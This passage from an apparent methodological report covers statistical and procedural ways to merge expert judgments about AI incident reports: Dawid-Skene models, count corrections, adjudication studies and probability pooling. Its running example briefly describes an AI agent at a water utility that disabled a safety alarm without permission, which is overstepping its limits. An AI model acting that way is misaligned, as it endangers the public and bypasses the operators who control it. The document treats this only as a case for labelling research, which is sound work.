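With N reports, and yᵢ equal to 1 if the rater said yes to report i and 0 otherwise, the rates in step 4 are

base rate = Σ wᵢ / N

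s = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

f = Σ (1 − wᵢ)yᵢ / Σ (1 − wᵢ)

This example uses an invented set of 100 reports and three raters, A, B and C. The last three columns give the probability that each report is genuine.

| A, B, C | Reports | Majority start | After one round | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| yes, yes, no | 2 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
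| no, yes, yes | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| no, no, yes | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| no, no, no | 80 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected genuine incidents | | 6 | 6.1 | 8.2 |

The majority vote labels 6 reports as incidents and 94 as ordinary. A said yes to 5 of the 6 and to 2 of the 94, which gives s = 0.83 and f = 0.02. B's figures are the same. C said yes to 4 of the 6 and to 10 of the 94, which gives s = 0.67 and f = 0.11. A yes from A therefore multiplies the odds that a report is an incident by 39, and a yes from C multiplies them by 6.3.

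For the report that A and C labeled yes and B labeled no, the odds are 6/94 × 39.2 × 0.17 × 6.27 = 2.7, or a probability of 0.73. The same calculation gives the rest of the column. Recalculating the rates with these probabilities lowers C's sensitivity to 0.58, because the reports that C's yes votes helped classify as incidents now count for less.

Dawid and Skene described the algorithm as "slow but sure". Here, three rounds raise the expected number of incidents only from 6 to 6.5. It eventually settles at 8.2, with s = 0.70 and f = 0.014 for A and B, and s = 0.50 and f = 0.11 for C. Giving each report its more probable label then reproduces the majority vote exactly. The model adds only an estimate that about two more incidents lie among the outvoted reports.

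### Rare incidents leave little to learn from

Sensitivity is hard to estimate because only genuine incidents provide information about it, and the running example has 100 of them among 10,000 reports. If we knew which reports those were, counting a rater's yes votes on them would give a 95 per cent interval of 0.61 to 0.79 for the rater's sensitivity. The Dawid-Skene model is fitted without that information. Even with 30,000 readings and all the model's assumptions satisfied, the interval widens to about 0.50 to 0.90, and the estimated number of genuine incidents could be anywhere from about 60 to 165.

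The result can also depend on the starting labels, because EM improves its estimates step by step and may stop at a solution that isn't the best one. An estimate of exactly 0 or 1 stays fixed in later rounds. For example, if A had never cast a lone yes in the small table, A's false-positive rate would have started at 0. Every report that A flagged would then have counted as certainly genuine, which would have kept the rate at 0. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that EM often produces implausible estimates of 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's original results, and that its labels tend to be overconfident.

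Another solution fits the votes equally well. It swaps the names of the two categories and treats all the raters as usually wrong. Starting from a majority vote normally avoids it.

Correlated errors distort the estimates more. In the earlier variant of the running example with badly documented incidents and alarming-looking ordinary reports, the model estimates 505 incidents instead of 100. Its estimate of each rater's sensitivity, 0.69, is nearly right, but it estimates the false-positive rate at 0.02 instead of 0.05. The raters appear more accurate than they are because the model has, in effect, sorted reports by whether they alarm people.

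Nothing in the votes would reveal the mistake. With three raters and yes-or-no answers, the model has seven unknowns and the votes supply seven independent proportions, so the model can usually match them exactly. With four or more raters, there are more proportions than unknowns, which allows some checking of the fit.

Assuming a single true answer causes a different problem. Suppose the other two raters in the water-utility case regularly reject the AI researcher's view that silenced alarms are an early warning. The model will then assign him a high false-positive rate and give his yes less weight on every report, including those where all three share the same idea of danger. Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) warn in *STABLEVAL* that misapplying such a model could obscure genuine minority perspectives, though their own method builds on the same kind of model.

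When five dentists checked X-rays for tooth decay, only the fifth saw decay in 789 of the teeth. Pullin and colleagues fitted the model and found that the first four were very good at recognising healthy teeth but less good at recognising decay, while the fifth was the other way round. That reading is plausible, but it depends on the first four not sharing a blind spot.

### What priors and known test items repair

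A *prior* is an assumption about the error rates that the model combines with the votes. It works much like adding imaginary observations. By default, Pullin and colleagues add eight for each true label, 60 per cent of them correct. A rater who caught all three genuine incidents they saw then has an estimated sensitivity of roughly 0.71 instead of 1. The prior keeps estimates from getting stuck at 0 or 1, and favours the solution in which raters are usually right over the one in which they are usually wrong.

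Default priors may work badly for rare categories. The same software adds three imaginary items to each category when it estimates the base rate. This hardly matters for 10,000 reports, but in a sample of 100 with one genuine incident it would raise the estimate from 1 per cent to almost 4 per cent. A more flexible *hierarchical* version of the model assumes that raters resemble one another to some degree, so it uses data from colleagues to help estimate the error rates of an expert who has seen few incidents.

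Test items with known labels add evidence about each rater's error rates. *VGGSounder* (2025), a project that labels sounds and sights in video clips, fixed the labels of a trusted subset and used them to set each annotator's starting error rates. Its in-house experts had no track record, so the project chose to trust them and gave them a prior worth 50 observations. If an expert labelled few clips, the data could do little to change that prior.

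With only two raters, error rates can't be estimated without outside information. Even for yes-or-no answers, there are five unknowns and only three independent proportions, so many sets of error rates fit equally well. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to two language models that classified developers' comments. It started from 400 items that people had labelled and used priors that favoured correct answers. With two raters, those choices largely determine which of the possible solutions the method gives.

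When incidents are rare, it is hard to find enough positive test items. Measuring a sensitivity of 0.7 to within 0.1 takes about 80 genuine incidents, and at a base rate of 1 per cent, a random sample would need about 8,000 reports to contain that many. An organisation can collect known incidents instead, but raters may be more likely to label a report an incident when incidents are common in the test. Test items also don't help correct errors that raters share, unless someone uses them to check how often raters are wrong together.

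### Do these models beat a majority vote?

Several related models make different compromises. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) compares some of them. One, WAWA, gives each annotator a single weight based on agreement with the current consensus. MACE looks for spammers by assuming that annotators either give the true answer or produce noise. GLAD adds the difficulty of each item, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

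1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is larger for easier items.

Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, point out that GLAD assumes each rater is equally good at recognising both categories. This matters when one category is rare. A rater in the running example is right on about 95 per cent of all reports, nearly all of which are ordinary. If sensitivity were also 95 per cent, a no vote would be very strong evidence against a genuine incident, and a report with two yes votes and one no would have only a 16 per cent chance of being genuine, rather than 38 per cent.

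Singer and colleagues therefore built CC-Rasch, which gives raters a separate ability, and items a separate difficulty, for each category. They tested it on public datasets with known answers, against older methods and one called PLAT that was designed for imbalanced labels. The table gives the average share of rare-category items that each method found in the yes-or-no datasets:

| Method | All 16 datasets | Fewer than five labels per item |
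|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| GLAD | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| PLAT | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| CC-Rasch | 0.86 | 0.82 |

On average, Dawid-Skene found more rare items than a majority vote, but the advantage disappeared when items had fewer than five labels, as they usually do on expert panels. On the most imbalanced dataset, where the rare category made up 1 item in 20, Dawid-Skene found 60 per cent of the rare items and the majority vote found 80 per cent. Those figures would fit a dataset with only five rare items, so the difference may be a single item.

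PLAT and CC-Rasch found more rare items, but partly by labelling more items as rare. On a product-classification dataset with three labels per item, CC-Rasch found 0.83 of the rare items, compared with 0.61 for a majority vote. However, its macro F1 score, which penalises false alarms as well as misses, was 0.71, and PLAT's was 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the majority vote. An organisation could make a similar trade-off with a plain vote by requiring fewer votes to label an item as rare.

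Singer and colleagues also compared CC-Rasch with methods that learn each rater's error rates from known test items. Those methods did about as well as CC-Rasch or better on balanced data, but fell behind as one category became rarer. Some genuine cases are harder to recognise than others, so knowing the raters' error rates is not always enough.

How much Dawid-Skene helps depends on how much the raters differ. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven votes per item and found Dawid-Skene six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. The advantage shrank to 3.0 to 3.5 points without adversarial annotators, and grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false ones, as cautious experts do. But the simulated annotators erred independently, as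 Dawid-Skene assumes.

In the same simulations, a simpler weighting rule with one reliability score per annotator was only as accurate as a majority vote when each item had three votes. Each vote made up a third of the consensus used to score it, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items, so even adversarial annotators got nearly full weight.

*STABLEVAL* asked whether such models make rankings of AI systems more dependable. Instead of choosing the most probable label, the method keeps the probabilities and gives each response its expected score. Bonagiri and colleagues first simulated annotators with known truth and measured the mean squared error of each method:

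| Simulated setting | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 labels per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| 5 labels per item | 2.62 | 1.56 | 2.36 |
| 9 labels per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| 40% adversarial annotators | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

(All errors are in thousandths.) Dawid-Skene had the lowest error throughout. STABLEVAL usually beat the majority vote, but not with three labels per item.

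They then measured how much the ranking of systems changed on four real datasets when they dropped some of the annotators. On MT-Bench, where 65 annotators had judged 960 chatbot responses and often disagreed, the average variation in a system's rank was 0.26 places with a majority vote, 0.22 with Dawid-Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. On two datasets with higher agreement, no method's ranking changed. On the smallest dataset, with two annotators and 39 responses, STABLEVAL was the least stable, at 0.59 places compared with 0.50 for the other two methods.

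A stable ranking can still be wrong, and these tests don't involve rare events. For a panel of three experts, the evidence favours a plain vote with a well-chosen threshold, unless the organisation has good reason to think the experts' error rates differ greatly and has enough known incidents to measure those rates.

### Correcting the count

Error rates can be useful even if they don't change any label, because they allow an organisation to correct its totals. Suppose that a voting rule has sensitivity S and false-positive rate F, and that a share t of reports is genuine. The share of positive labels, m, will be

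m = S × t + F × (1 − t)

Du, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Estimation of Malware Detection Metrics in the Absence of Ground Truth*, derive this relationship for virus scanners that vote on whether a file is malicious. Solving it for t gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

t = (m − F) / (S − F)

In the running example, the majority rule has S = 0.784 and F = 0.00725, and it labels about 150 of the 10,000 reports as incidents. The corrected share is (0.01502 − 0.00725) / (0.784 − 0.00725) = 0.01, or 100 incidents. The same correction also gives 100 incidents for the one-vote and unanimity rules, which label 1,509 and 36 reports as incidents.

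Adding up the probabilities from the first table in this part also gives 100. Giving each report its more probable label would count 36 as genuine, because only reports with three yes votes are more likely genuine than not.

Uncorrected counts also distort trends. If the number of genuine incidents doubled from 100 to 200, the majority rule's positive labels would rise by only 52 per cent, from 150 to 228, because the number of false alarms would barely change.

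The problem gets worse as the base rate falls. Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content violating its rules by having a language model label a new random sample every day (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). Suppose that 0.1 per cent of views are violations, and that the labeller has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Among a million views, it would catch 900 of the 1,000 violations and also flag 999 harmless views. About half of the detections would be false, and the measured share would be 90 per cent too high.

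For this reason, Pinterest tunes its labelling instructions mainly to avoid false positives. It normally publishes the uncorrected figure, and Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. In the running example, the false-positive rate is almost half of the measured share. Their specialists also found that most false positives were borderline cases under the policy, so some of what the formula subtracts as error may be disagreement about where the policy draws the line.

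### How uncertain is the corrected count?

An organisation has to estimate S and F from reports with known answers, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected figure. If the estimates are independent, Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance as

Var(t) ≈ [Var(m) + t² × Var(S) + (1 − t)² × Var(F)] / (S − F)²

When incidents are rare, t² is tiny and (1 − t)² is close to 1, so uncertainty about false positives matters far more than uncertainty about misses. Suppose that the organisation tests its panel on 100 known incidents and 1,000 known ordinary reports. The 95 per cent margins around the corrected count of 100 are then:

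| Rule | Positive labels | S | F | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of three | 1,509 | 0.973 | 0.1426 | ±270 |
| At least two of three | 150 | 0.784 | 0.00725 | ±74 |
| All three | 36 | 0.343 | 0.000125 | ±48 |

For the majority rule, testing on 10,000 ordinary reports instead of 1,000 would reduce the margin from 74 to 39, while testing on 1,000 known incidents instead of 100 would leave it at 74. This is because 1,000 ordinary reports should produce about 7 false alarms, and a chance difference of only a few changes the corrected count substantially. With 12 false alarms the corrected count would be 39, and with 3 it would be 154. With enough false alarms, the formula gives a negative number of incidents.

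The strictest rule, unanimity, gives the most precise total here, although it misses two thirds of the incidents. This is another reason to use separate thresholds for statistics and escalation. The margin for unanimity is only a rough guide, because a test on 1,000 ordinary reports would usually produce no false alarms.

The organisation should measure S and F for the merged label directly instead of calculating them from individual raters' error rates. In the variant with shared errors, the majority rule produces 403 positive labels. Correcting that count with the values of S and F for independent raters gives an estimate of 425 incidents, while correcting it with the panel's true rates gives 100. The test reports should also resemble the real ones. Dobi and colleagues draw theirs from the same daily samples, because a set of easy cases would understate the errors.

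Correcting the total to 100 doesn't change any labels, even if the correction is perfect. The majority rule's positive labels still include 72 false alarms, and the 22 incidents it missed are still among the other 9,850 reports. Somebody has to reread the reports to find these errors.

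## Disagreements that discussion settles and disagreements that it does not

One way to organise that rereading is *adjudication*, which means settling a disagreement by discussion or by a further expert's decision. It usually takes four steps:

1. The experts label every report alone, and the organisation stores these first labels.
2. A rule picks out the disagreements that need discussion. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of chatbots' advice, a gap of two or more points between two raters' scores triggers adjudication. The raters only keep track of one-point gaps, in case these reveal a steady bias.
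3. The experts exchange labels and reasons, preferably in writing, and look at the evidence again.
4. They agree on a final label, which may be one that neither chose at first, and record why. If they can't agree, somebody else decides. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI tutors, gives that job to a senior researcher.

Some projects skip the discussion. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two annotators reviewed cancer patients' records, and a senior haematologist alone settled the questions on which they differed. If the haematologist also abstained, the study dropped the question. An incident database that dropped such cases would lose its most puzzling events.

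In the running example, the three raters disagree on about 1,474 of the 10,000 reports, 63 of which are genuine incidents. Discussing them all at ten minutes per report would take about 740 working hours across the three raters. If every discussion reached the correct label, the merged labels would catch 97 incidents with one false alarm, whereas the majority vote catches 78 with 72 false alarms. If the raters always settled on the majority's view, the merged labels would be the same as the majority vote's.

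Much of the possible gain comes from 19 genuine incidents that only one rater recognises, which are mixed in with 1,340 ordinary reports that also got a single yes. Discussion can help a lone expert persuade the others. *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, by Schaekermann, Law and colleagues, cites research on eye disease in which doctors who discussed photographs in person found substantially more disease than a majority vote did.

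Adjudication can't help with incidents that every rater dismisses, because nobody disagrees about them. There are only about 3 of those in the running example, but 17 in the variant where a third of the incidents are badly documented.

### What discussion can repair

In the water-utility case, a discussion would quickly correct the lawyer's misreading. It would also show the experts that they need to ask the utility what the AI agent had permission to do. They could agree on a rule for what counts as a "serious disruption" and apply it to every similar report. But the AI researcher and the water engineer may fully understand each other by the end and still vote as before.

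Research on sleep recordings shows in detail why experts disagree. Experts label each 30-second window of a recording as awake or as one of four stages of sleep. Schaekermann, Law and colleagues had three sleep technologists label 1,920 windows independently. The technologists disagreed on 29 per cent of them, and then met to discuss 30 of the disputed windows.

The experts disagreed most often because a window contained more than one stage and they had to decide which was dominant, or because they had set their screens to different scales, which made the same signal look different. In three cases, a label depended on whether the expert had already viewed the rest of the recording. Some disagreements carried over from an earlier window and disappeared once the experts had settled the first one.

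Experts may label an incident differently because one has read a later news article that the others haven't seen. Two experts may also disagree about an incident's cause only because they disagree about when it began. Giving everyone the same documents would prevent the first kind of disagreement without any discussion.

*Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), a larger study, used 36 experts in panels of three. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 windows. Each expert then reviewed the disputed windows in turn, under a pseudonym, and had to cite a rule from the official guidelines for each decision. The share of windows with unanimous labels rose from 56 to 84 per cent, but 1,667 of the disputes (37 per cent) remained.

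Another round might have settled some of these disagreements. Each expert had only one turn, so the first reviewer saw the others' votes but not their reasons, and could not respond once the others gave them.

Panels whose members differed in experience or location disagreed more at first and left more disputes unresolved. The best predictor of a lasting dispute was experts citing different features of the signal, above all slow brain waves. This finding is partly circular, because experts who chose different sleep stages had to cite different rules, which mention different features. Still, the people who maintain the guidelines can use it to see which definitions need work.

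### Deference, pressure and lost first labels

The three technologists who met in person reached a unanimous decision on all 30 windows, though they could have declared a case irresolvable. They had no time limit. One technologist's first labels matched the final ones no better than chance, with a kappa of 0.02, compared with 0.63 and 0.50 for the other two.

Over all 1,920 windows, the third technologist agreed with the majority about as closely as the other two did. Perhaps the third technologist happened to be wrong about many of the 30 cases, or perhaps the other two were more persuasive. There was no answer key, so the labels alone don't show which explanation is right.

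Social pressure may influence these discussions. While designing their system, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues watched experts adjudicate in person and by video. They saw jokes about colleagues' grading styles and a bias towards the experts who were most dominant or seemed most expert. The final system therefore used pseudonyms and written comments. One participant said of the result, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective."

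No cases stayed unresolved in person, compared with 37 per cent online, but the difference can't be attributed to pressure to agree alone because the in-person group also had unlimited time. Still, an organisation should be wary of a panel that always agrees. It can reduce the risk that experts agree because of pressure by collecting written reasons before anybody speaks, having senior experts speak last, and allowing "unresolved" as an outcome.

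Keeping the experts' first labels is just as important, because labels given after a discussion are no longer independent, so nobody can use them to measure agreement between experts or to estimate individual error rates. The first labels can't replace the final ones either. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), language models simulated debates between two experts, starting from the experts' original labels, and reached the experts' real consensus in only about half of the cases.

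### Agreed labels as a benchmark for models

The MIT AI Incident Tracker pilot of June 2026, described earlier, shows how much a short discussion can matter. Its ten incidents included one from each of seven risk domains and three more from the most common domains. Before the two reviewers talked, their weighted kappa was 0.31 for the severity of harm and 0.56 for the risk level under the EU AI Act. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, because the reviewers rated ten kinds of harm for each incident, and the EU figure on only ten.

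MIT suggests that the reviewers differed because of their experience, incomplete reports and categories that require judgment. The reviewers settled every difference, and their agreed labels became the benchmark for eight language models. MIT counted a model as comparable to human experts if it agreed with these labels at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

On severity and two other classifications, several models passed this test straight away. On EU risk level, four of the eight models had a kappa below zero. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every classification.

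Matching this benchmark shows that a model can reproduce the labels two people settled on after discussion. It is weaker evidence that the model is as good as a reviewer, because the model is compared with the final labels, while the human score compares the reviewers with each other before discussion. Suppose two reviewers agree on 6 of 10 incidents, then discuss the other four and adopt each reviewer's label on two of them. Each reviewer's original labels then match the final labels on 8 incidents. A model that matches 7 beats the human score of 6, although it did worse than both reviewers.

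MIT also tested the clarifications on the same ten incidents it used to develop them, and plans to check the new instructions on others. Even if the two reviewers agree perfectly on those, their labels could be wrong, because they may share a mistaken view of severity.

### Why agreement can rise while kappa stays the same

Discussion can also change the rule that experts apply. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) and a coworker independently judged 120 conversations in which an AI agent served airline or retail customers. They answered three questions about each conversation, including whether the agent had followed the company's policy. They agreed on that question in 65.0 per cent of cases, with a kappa of 0.317.

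They then held one pre-planned meeting, where they agreed to count a conversation as compliant if its final outcome complied with the policy, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it along the way. Both judged all 120 conversations again, still independently. Agreement rose to 74.2 per cent, but kappa was 0.306.

Both annotators now said "compliant" more often, which kept kappa from rising. Im's figures imply that this raised the agreement expected by chance from 0.49 to 0.63, which cancelled out the improvement. AC1, which subtracts less for chance when answers are lopsided, rose from 0.315 to 0.595.

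The new rule made the two annotators agree more often overall but less often about violations, the rarer answer and the one a safety team would be looking for. Both saw a violation in at least 30 conversations in the first round but in only 13 in the second. When one annotator saw a violation, the other did too at least 59 per cent of the time before the meeting and 46 per cent of the time afterwards.

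The two annotators then discussed the remaining disagreements and settled all of them, giving written reasons. They decided that 24 of the 31 disputed policy cases were violations. So they had first disagreed on 24 of the final 37 violations, and a reader who saw only the final labels would not know this.

Im kept the first labels and used them to check the study's main comparison of four automatic ways to evaluate the agents. The main conclusions held without the adjudicated labels, but the order of the evaluators on policy compliance changed. Im therefore doesn't rank them on compliance, and suggests breaking the policy into clauses that people or software could check one at a time.

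The discussion also showed that the instructions didn't cover cases where a customer confirmed a change and left before the agent had made it. The annotators decided that the agent should still have made the change, and applied this rule to all seven such conversations. Unlike a label, a rule like this can also be used on later cases.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that neither discussion nor averaging can settle some disagreements. They had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. After a 90-minute training session together, the psychiatrists independently scored each reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, using a written description of each score.

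The table shows five of the factors. "Boundaries" covers how clearly a reply states the model's limits and advises professional help. The two middle columns give intraclass correlations, the reliability measure used earlier for averaged grades.

| Factor | Alpha | One rater | Average of three | Mean scores of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | −0.203 | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82, 3.54, 2.13 |
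| Likelihood of harm | −0.014 | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33, 3.96, 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | −0.001 | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32, 3.94, 4.73 |
| Empathy | −0.024 | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19, 3.65, 2.94 |
| Active listening | 0.209 | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94, 3.72, 3.54 |

Single-rater reliability was below 0.40 for every factor, the minimum that Jafari and colleagues consider acceptable. They also report that raters disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, although their figures show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations. Scores deviated from their mean by an average of 0.602 points for replies about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for attention-deficit disorder. The gap between suicidal thoughts and attention-deficit disorder is only about a seventh of a point.

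The raters differed consistently. Psychiatrist C gave 92 per cent of replies a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 replies that A scored 4. This explains much of the negative alpha, which can occur even when raters don't rank replies in opposite orders. For example, if one rater always gave a 4 and the other always gave a 2, alpha would be close to −1.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. B worried that a safe but cold reply would drive people away before they got help. C stressed cultural context and gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A required only that the reply suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

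A and C could both see whether a reply contained that reminder, but they disagreed about whether an AI should give it. This is a *disagreement of principle*, in which experts agree on the facts but hold different standards.

### Is this disagreement really impossible to resolve?

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have helped, for three reasons. The psychiatrists had already trained together, and more training might have produced conformity. The interviews suggested that they had different outlooks, so agreement would require somebody to give up a clinical philosophy. Adjudication also assumes that there is a correct answer to find. These arguments are reasonable, but the study didn't test whether adjudication would have failed.

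More raters would make the average rating more reliable, but the average could still misdescribe a reply. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the ratings of about 11 such psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.80 on the pooled ratings, and about 42 would be needed to reach it for boundaries. If A gives a 4 for boundaries and C gives a 2, the average is 3, which the written scale defines as a partial disclaimer, even though the reply may contain no disclaimer.

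The low correlations also depend on the replies in the sample. Average harm scores were between 3.9 and 4.8 out of 5, so the psychiatrists saw few replies as dangerous. Reliability falls when there is little real difference between the items, as kappa does when incidents are rare. The same three psychiatrists might have produced higher correlations on a sample with more dangerous replies.

Part of the disagreement may be a simple mistake. On Jafari and colleagues' written scale, a harm score of 5 means no foreseeable harm, yet they take C's high scores as evidence that C saw more danger than the others. That would fit C's strictness on other factors. Either C thought the replies were nearly harmless, or C read the scale backwards. If C read it backwards, a short conversation could have corrected hundreds of ratings.

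The scale for boundaries also has a gap. A score of 2 is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the model's role. A reply that has no disclaimer, doesn't overstep and recommends a doctor fits neither description. A and C could score such a reply in opposite ways without misunderstanding anything. It would be better to ask separately whether the reply says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional care. The psychiatrists would probably agree on most of the answers.

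Missing information also causes disagreement. The psychiatrists saw one invented message and one reply, without the user's age, history or circumstances. B said that each rater had to imagine the person receiving the reply, and that different raters might imagine different people. A fuller description of the user could remove this disagreement, although real chatbots often lack the same information.

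It is also impossible to separate a clinical outlook from one person's habits, because the researchers chose only three psychiatrists with different specialties and orientations, one for each outlook. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so there is no measure of how often they would disagree with their own earlier scores. The explanations came after the ratings and may partly be rationalisations.

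### What a clearer rule can settle

Other studies show that mental health experts can agree much better about suicide when the question is narrower or the rule is more detailed. In *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026), three psychiatrists sorted posts from an online suicide forum into four levels of risk. Without any joint training, each pair had a weighted kappa of 0.94 to 0.96. They sorted only 20 posts, however, and all three worked in the same hospital department. They were also judging how much danger the writer was in, which established clinical scales cover, whereas Jafari and colleagues asked how well an AI had replied.

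*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to addressing that question. Six clinicians judged how safely chatbots behaved in 90 simulated conversations. Three of them rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. The clinicians trained together first and used a form with 30 specific items. Alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on 75 per cent of the ratings.

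Their instructions settle the question that divided A and C. A chatbot that fails to say it is an AI gets the middle rating, "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians can apply this rule whether they think the omission is dangerous or trivial.

Some sharp disagreements remained. When two clinicians gave different ratings, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm", which made up 27.5 per cent of such pairs. The clinicians all worked for the company that developed the test and received feedback on their consistency during the study, so clinicians from elsewhere might have agreed less. The two studies differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement came from the rules, but reliability in this field clearly need not be near zero.

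Jafari and colleagues are right that averaging can't decide whether an AI must always identify itself. At least for labelling, an organisation can settle the question with a policy if someone has the authority to set one. The experts can keep their own views, and the organisation can publish the rule so that others can object to it, which is more open than leaving the decision to whoever argues best in a meeting.

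The same approach would work for the water utility. The organisation could rule that an AI agent which disables a safety alarm without permission has caused a serious incident, whatever the outcome. The water engineer could then vote yes while still regarding the event as an ordinary fault. This only works for kinds of event that the organisation foresaw. For an unprecedented event, the experts have to fall back on their own ideas of what is dangerous, which are what divided them originally.

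## Merging judgments of severity and of the probability of catastrophe

Experts who fall back on their own ideas of danger are often estimating a probability without stating it. For example, almost any event "could have led to catastrophe" through some chain of bad luck. An expert who applies that label must mean that the chance was high enough to matter, but the label doesn't specify how high that is, so each expert uses a private cutoff. The OECD's definition of a hazard, which uses the phrase "could plausibly lead" to harm, doesn't specify a probability either.

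Suppose three experts estimate how likely the silenced alarm at the water utility was to end in mass casualties if the engineer had not happened to visit:

| Expert | Probability | Private cutoff | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | Yes |
| B | 2% | 10% | No |
| C | 40% | 10% | Yes |

A and B agree exactly about the danger but vote differently. A and C vote the same way, although C's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is 20 times A's. If the panel discusses only split votes, A and B might argue about pumps for an hour without A and C ever learning how much their estimates differ.

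Reasonable people can have different cutoffs because they weigh errors differently. If missing such an event is R times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to say yes when the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + R). A's cutoff corresponds to an R of 99, and B's to an R of 9. Their votes therefore combine a forecast with a value judgment, and they may disagree about the value judgment on principle. An organisation can separate the two by asking experts only for probabilities and setting the cutoff itself, much as it would set a vote threshold. It also has to define "catastrophe" and specify which circumstances the experts should imagine changing.

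### Five experts and three kinds of average

Suppose five experts put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1, 0.1, 1, 10 and 30 per cent. Merging these estimates by taking the mean gives 8.2 per cent, while taking the median gives 1 per cent.

A third option is the geometric mean of the odds. It converts each probability p to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back:

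o = p / (1 − p)

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5)

The five odds are 0.001, 0.001, 0.010, 0.111 and 0.429. The pooled odds are 0.0137, a probability of about 1.4 per cent. Statisticians call the mean a *linear pool*. They call this third rule a *logarithmic pool* because it averages the experts' log odds, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. On the log-odds scale, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent is about as big a step as going from 1 to 10 per cent.

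If the organisation instead asks whether the probability exceeds 5 per cent, a majority of three to two answers no. With an odd number of experts, a majority vote on a shared cutoff always gives the same answer as comparing the median with that cutoff. An organisation that escalates events above 5 per cent would escalate this one if it used the mean, but not under any of the other rules.

The rules also respond differently when one expert changes an answer:

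| Change to the panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Highest expert says 90% instead of 30% | 20.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| One of the lowest says 0.0001% instead of 0.1% | 8.2% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Middle expert says 10% instead of 1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 2.2% |

The mean is exactly right if one of the experts has the correct probability and we have no idea which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* begins with a case like this, in which one expert says 10 per cent and another says 1 per cent. The mean is 5.5 per cent and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2 per cent. The mean also suits decisions about escalation, because the expected loss is proportional to it if each expert is equally likely to be right.

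A single high answer can push the mean over a cutoff. If one of five experts says 30 per cent, the mean is at least 6 per cent, so an expert who says 30 per cent about everything would push every report over a cutoff of 5 per cent. One remedy in *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, is to trim some forecasts before averaging. In this example, dropping the highest and lowest answers gives 3.7 per cent. Trimming may remove an alarmist, but it may also remove the only expert who understood the event.

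The median is easy to explain and protects against extreme answers in both directions. But two of the five experts could raise their estimates to 99 per cent without moving it. It also depends only on the middle estimate, which makes it unstable when a panel splits into two groups.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it gives substantial weight to confident low answers. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) links the choice of pooling rule to the way forecasts are scored, and pairs the logarithmic pool with the *log loss*, a penalty of −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under this penalty, an expert who gives a very low probability risks a large loss if wrong. If the catastrophe occurs, an expert who said 30 per cent loses 1.2 points, one who said 1 per cent loses 4.6, and one who said 0.1 per cent loses 6.9.

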